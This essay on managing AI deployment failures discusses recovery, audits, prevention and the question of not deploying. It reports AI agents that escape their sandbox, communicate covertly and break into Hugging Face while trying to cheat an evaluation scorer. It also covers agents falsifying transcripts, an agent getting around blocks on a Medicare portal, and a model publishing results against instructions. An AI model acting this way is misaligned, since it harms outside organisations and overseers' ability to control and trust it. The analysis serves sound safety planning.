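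Dividing the immediate harm by the hourly harm gives how many hours of ongoing harm would equal it. In the first example this is 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, so an operator that already recovers much faster than that gains little from more speed. Preventing one in 20 such incidents would avoid more harm than cutting every recovery from two days to an hour.

### Harm that nobody can take back

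When a secret leaks, the loss depends on whether the owner can replace it. In October 2026, intruders took access keys that developers had stored with OpenCode, a programming tool. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* reports that some of them were billed for requests they had not made. Most of this harm builds up over time, so cancelling a key quickly limits it. Hugging Face now renews its administrators' keys more often, which shortens the time a stolen key works. A customer's home address or medical history cannot be replaced, and most of the harm is done once a stranger has read it.

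Even a quick withdrawal can come too late. OpenAI's long-running model published its results from a programming contest on GitHub against instructions. The company soon closed the post, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in the contest cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The results were harmless, but a customer list could have spread the same way.

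A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian does most of the harm within a second. Stopping the fleet can't undo that harm, but it protects other pedestrians from the same fault. The operator should therefore count the first injury separately from later ones, because a fault shared by 1,000 cars can keep injuring people until somebody stops them.

Once a model's weights are stolen or published, the operator no longer controls how long the harm lasts. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. It adds that a small team with a model's weights can often remove its safeguards cheaply.

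If a model helps an attacker, the operator can close the account, but the attacker keeps the answers. Closing the account quickly still helps if the attack needs 20 answers and the operator notices after three, but only prevention helps if a single answer is enough.

### Slow harm

Some failures do almost no immediate harm but cause a large loss because they last for years. Suppose the retailer's assistant quotes a delivery charge that is $1 too high in 500 of its million daily responses, and the customers pay it. This uses only half the error budget, and the rate has been the same since launch, so an alert that looks for a rise never goes off. The charge would take minutes to correct, but nobody knows it is wrong, and after three years customers have paid about $550,000 too much.

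To find such faults, the operator has to check totals on a schedule, for example by comparing a year's charges with the price list. Other slow harm never appears in the operator's records. For example, users might gradually lose a skill because the assistant does the work for them. To detect that, the operator would have to compare them over several months with similar people who don't use the assistant.

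Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. Each decision to hand work to a model may be sensible, but the staff who used to do that work leave or forget how, and eventually the company cannot switch the model off without stopping its own operations. Fast recovery no longer helps at that point, because the company has no working alternative to return to. Running a department without the model for a few days each year would show how dependent the company has become.

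### Faults that respond to the defence

Most calculations in site reliability engineering predict future failures from past ones, so they assume that the causes of failure don't adapt to the measures taken against them. A memory leak, for example, stays the same when an engineer adds a monitor for it. But attackers change their methods when something blocks them, and an agent pursuing a goal may do the same.

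Suppose each new wording of a harmful request has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter. An attacker who tries 500 wordings has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Attackers who learn from each refusal will need fewer attempts.

Persistence also weakens layered defences. If two independent barriers each stop 99% of attempts, a random fault gets past both once in 10,000 times. But an agent that keeps trying, and doesn't have to pass the first barrier again each time it fails at the second, needs about 100 attempts at each, or 200 in total. The second barrier is still useful, mainly because it gives a monitor more time to detect the attempts.

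A control can therefore stop working after a model update even if nobody changes it. OpenAI says its earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them, whereas its long-running model often kept trying. Testing the sandbox with the earlier models would have made it look safer than it was.

### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity evaluations of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model that it did not plan to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

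METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had several chances to act earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. The main dates in OpenAI's reports are these:

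| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unapproved message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads responders to an evaluation, but they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders investigate an outage and begin closing the weaknesses they find |
| 7 July | The evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents find a new route to the internet |
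| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts the investigation that uncovers the agents' activity |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |

The repair of 5 and 6 July closed the known route, which would probably have been enough for an ordinary fault, but the agents found another route within a day of the restart. Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might not have prevented the attack either, unless the responders had also asked why the agents were looking for a way out.

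OpenAI's containment came too late to limit the harm to Hugging Face. Activity on the message board fell after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the exposed credentials. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled. The delay also harmed OpenAI, because agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters before it stopped the remaining evaluations. It then quarantined the research model's weights and paused other work.

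Most of the agents' effort went into tasks they could not complete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents were looking for ways to cheat, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, but it did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible, which could remove a cause of such attacks that no barrier addresses.

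OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved the monitors after studying this incident, so they may do worse on the next one. In another test, adding the instructions and controls that ChatGPT uses made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding systems. If that reduction applied to the number of attackers, 700 would become seven, which could still be too many because a single agent started the main message board.

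METR found that the agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Investigators therefore need records from a system that the agents cannot alter. METR's findings are limited because its team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent caused a much smaller breach on 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia). OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the agent met repeated blocks on a website of Medicare statistics and got around them. It reached non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

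Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from government emails and messages. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency that runs the portal, and the agency took the portal offline on 15 September.

| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | 55 days |
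| From that record to the email | 29 days |
| From the email to the portal going offline | 5 days |

OpenAI sent the email to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, and nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The agency then spent several days confirming the weakness. OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time before the email "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*).

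Checking the facts is a good reason to delay a public announcement, which could also alert attackers to an open weakness, but a weaker reason to delay a private warning. OpenAI could have told the agency in August that it suspected a breach and would send details later. For at least 29 days, OpenAI had a record of the incident while the portal stayed online, and somebody else could have found the same weakness. If the files had held patients' records, an earlier warning would not have made them private again, but it could have let patients watch for fraud.

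An operator whose agents use other organisations' systems should keep a list of their security contacts and telephone them in an incident. It should also measure the time until the affected organisation can act, because stopping the agent does not fix the weakness it found.

### How far to rely on recovery

Developers and their critics disagree about how much developers can safely learn from failures of deployed systems. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues for iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually more capable systems and learning from each. OpenAI once expected a sudden jump to human-level AI, and it withheld its early GPT-2 model partly as practice for that moment. It now expects steady progress, which would make experience with today's system the best preparation for the next one and give society time to adjust. Limited use of OpenAI's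 long-running model supports this view, since it revealed faults that the company's tests had missed.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that this reasoning favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). His objection is strong for rare and severe failures, where the first clear evidence may be the disaster itself. The July incident adds another difficulty, because OpenAI had evidence in May and June but did not learn enough from it in time. OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release, and suggests limiting them to trusted users or releasing only tools built by the models. The remaining disagreement is about who decides that a model is that risky, and on what evidence.

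Bernardi and colleagues argue that society has to adapt to AI as well as restrict it, because training is getting cheaper. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more organisations become able to build a given model, restricting any one of them achieves less. Adapting means making harmful uses harder, blocking those that occur and limiting the damage from those that succeed. A company could defend against AI-written phishing emails, for example, by hiding its staff's contact details, requiring a second person's approval to open sensitive files, and keeping some false documents among the real ones to mislead a thief.

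Restrictions also hinder useful work. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish its investigators from attackers. It used an open-weight model on its own servers instead. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before an incident, though it does not conclude that such safeguards are wrong.

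Adaptation can be slow. A published model can reach the whole world in a day, while hospitals and town councils may take years to replace old software. If defences take three years to improve and a dangerous capability spreads in one, attackers have a two-year advantage. A restriction that delays the spread by 18 months reduces that advantage to six months, even if it eventually fails. Bernardi and colleagues likewise propose adaptation to complement restrictions rather than replace them.

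An older dispute concerns whether good organisations can run dangerous technology safely. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody expects and where trouble spreads faster than people can respond. Adding safeguards can make matters worse, because each one is another part that can interact with the others. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict some other technologies, and tolerate and improve the rest.

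High-reliability theorists, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied with examples of complex, fast-moving operations that rarely have serious accidents. They found that crews on US aircraft carriers train constantly, have several people check each step, and let even the most junior sailor on deck stop flight operations. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of US nuclear weapons. He found many close calls and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. Defenders of high-reliability theory can point out that none of the close calls led to an accidental nuclear explosion.

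Both theories fit the July incident. A shared service for installing software unexpectedly connected agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate, much as Perrow would predict. The responders on 27 June could also have stopped the evaluation, as a sailor can stop a landing, and OpenAI has since clarified who may do so. But carrier crews practise for years with equipment that changes slowly, while AI operators may receive a new model every few months, so their good record with the old model is weaker evidence about the new one.

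In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers cannot rely on recovery if an AI is far more capable than people, because it could prevent them from correcting it. Engineers normally learn by failing and trying again, but every earlier test would have involved a system too weak to prevent correction. Engineers would therefore have only one attempt with a system strong enough to do so, and an error could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot retrieve for repairs, and call for an international halt to the development of such systems.

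People who expect gradual progress argue, reasonably, that weaker systems should show the same faults in survivable form, so developers could fix each fault before building a more capable system. OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot", and METR could study it in detail. That approach works only if developers notice the fault and the fix still works on a system that is better at getting around it. The July incident raises doubts about both. It does not show that a system of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear is near, or that one would have hostile aims. Their argument is strongest as a limit on recovery planning. An operator cannot use fast shutdown to justify risking a failure that would leave nobody able to recover.

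### When to prevent, restrict or not deploy

Testing can rarely show that a severe failure is unlikely enough to justify running the system. A system that brings $10 million of benefits a year but could cause a $10 billion disaster is worth running only if the chance of disaster is below 0.1% a year. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 3,000 independent years of operation without a disaster, by the rule of three. Running 1,000 copies for three years would not be enough, because the copies share faults. The calculation also fails if an attacker can adapt. The operator will usually make more progress by reducing the possible loss than by trying to prove that a disaster is unlikely.

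| Kind of failure | Main protection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm builds up, and monitoring detects it | Fast recovery | The assistant gives wrong delivery dates |
| Harm builds up unnoticed | Scheduled audits | Customers pay $1 too much |
| Severe harm occurs at once, by a route the operator can close | Prevention | The assistant cannot open other customers' records |
| Severe harm occurs at once, and an attacker or agent can look for new routes | Restricted capability | An agent has no internet access and a low spending limit |
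| Nobody could repair the harm or withdraw the system, and no restriction makes the risk acceptable | No deployment | A developer does not publish a model that could help someone make a biological weapon |

Prevention should work even when the model does not follow its instructions. For example, the database can block access to other customers' addresses. When the operator cannot list every route to the harm, restricted capability limits what the system can reach, so that even a successful attack does bearable damage. Compensating actions can then deal with some of the remaining damage, such as a mistaken payment within the spending limit.

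A decision not to deploy can be temporary. The operator should write down what would change it, such as a safeguard that outside experts have failed to defeat, and who would judge the evidence. The decision also has to cover tests and internal use. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was also part of an internal evaluation. When an operator tests a model it considers too dangerous for customers, it should grant only access whose misuse it could tolerate.
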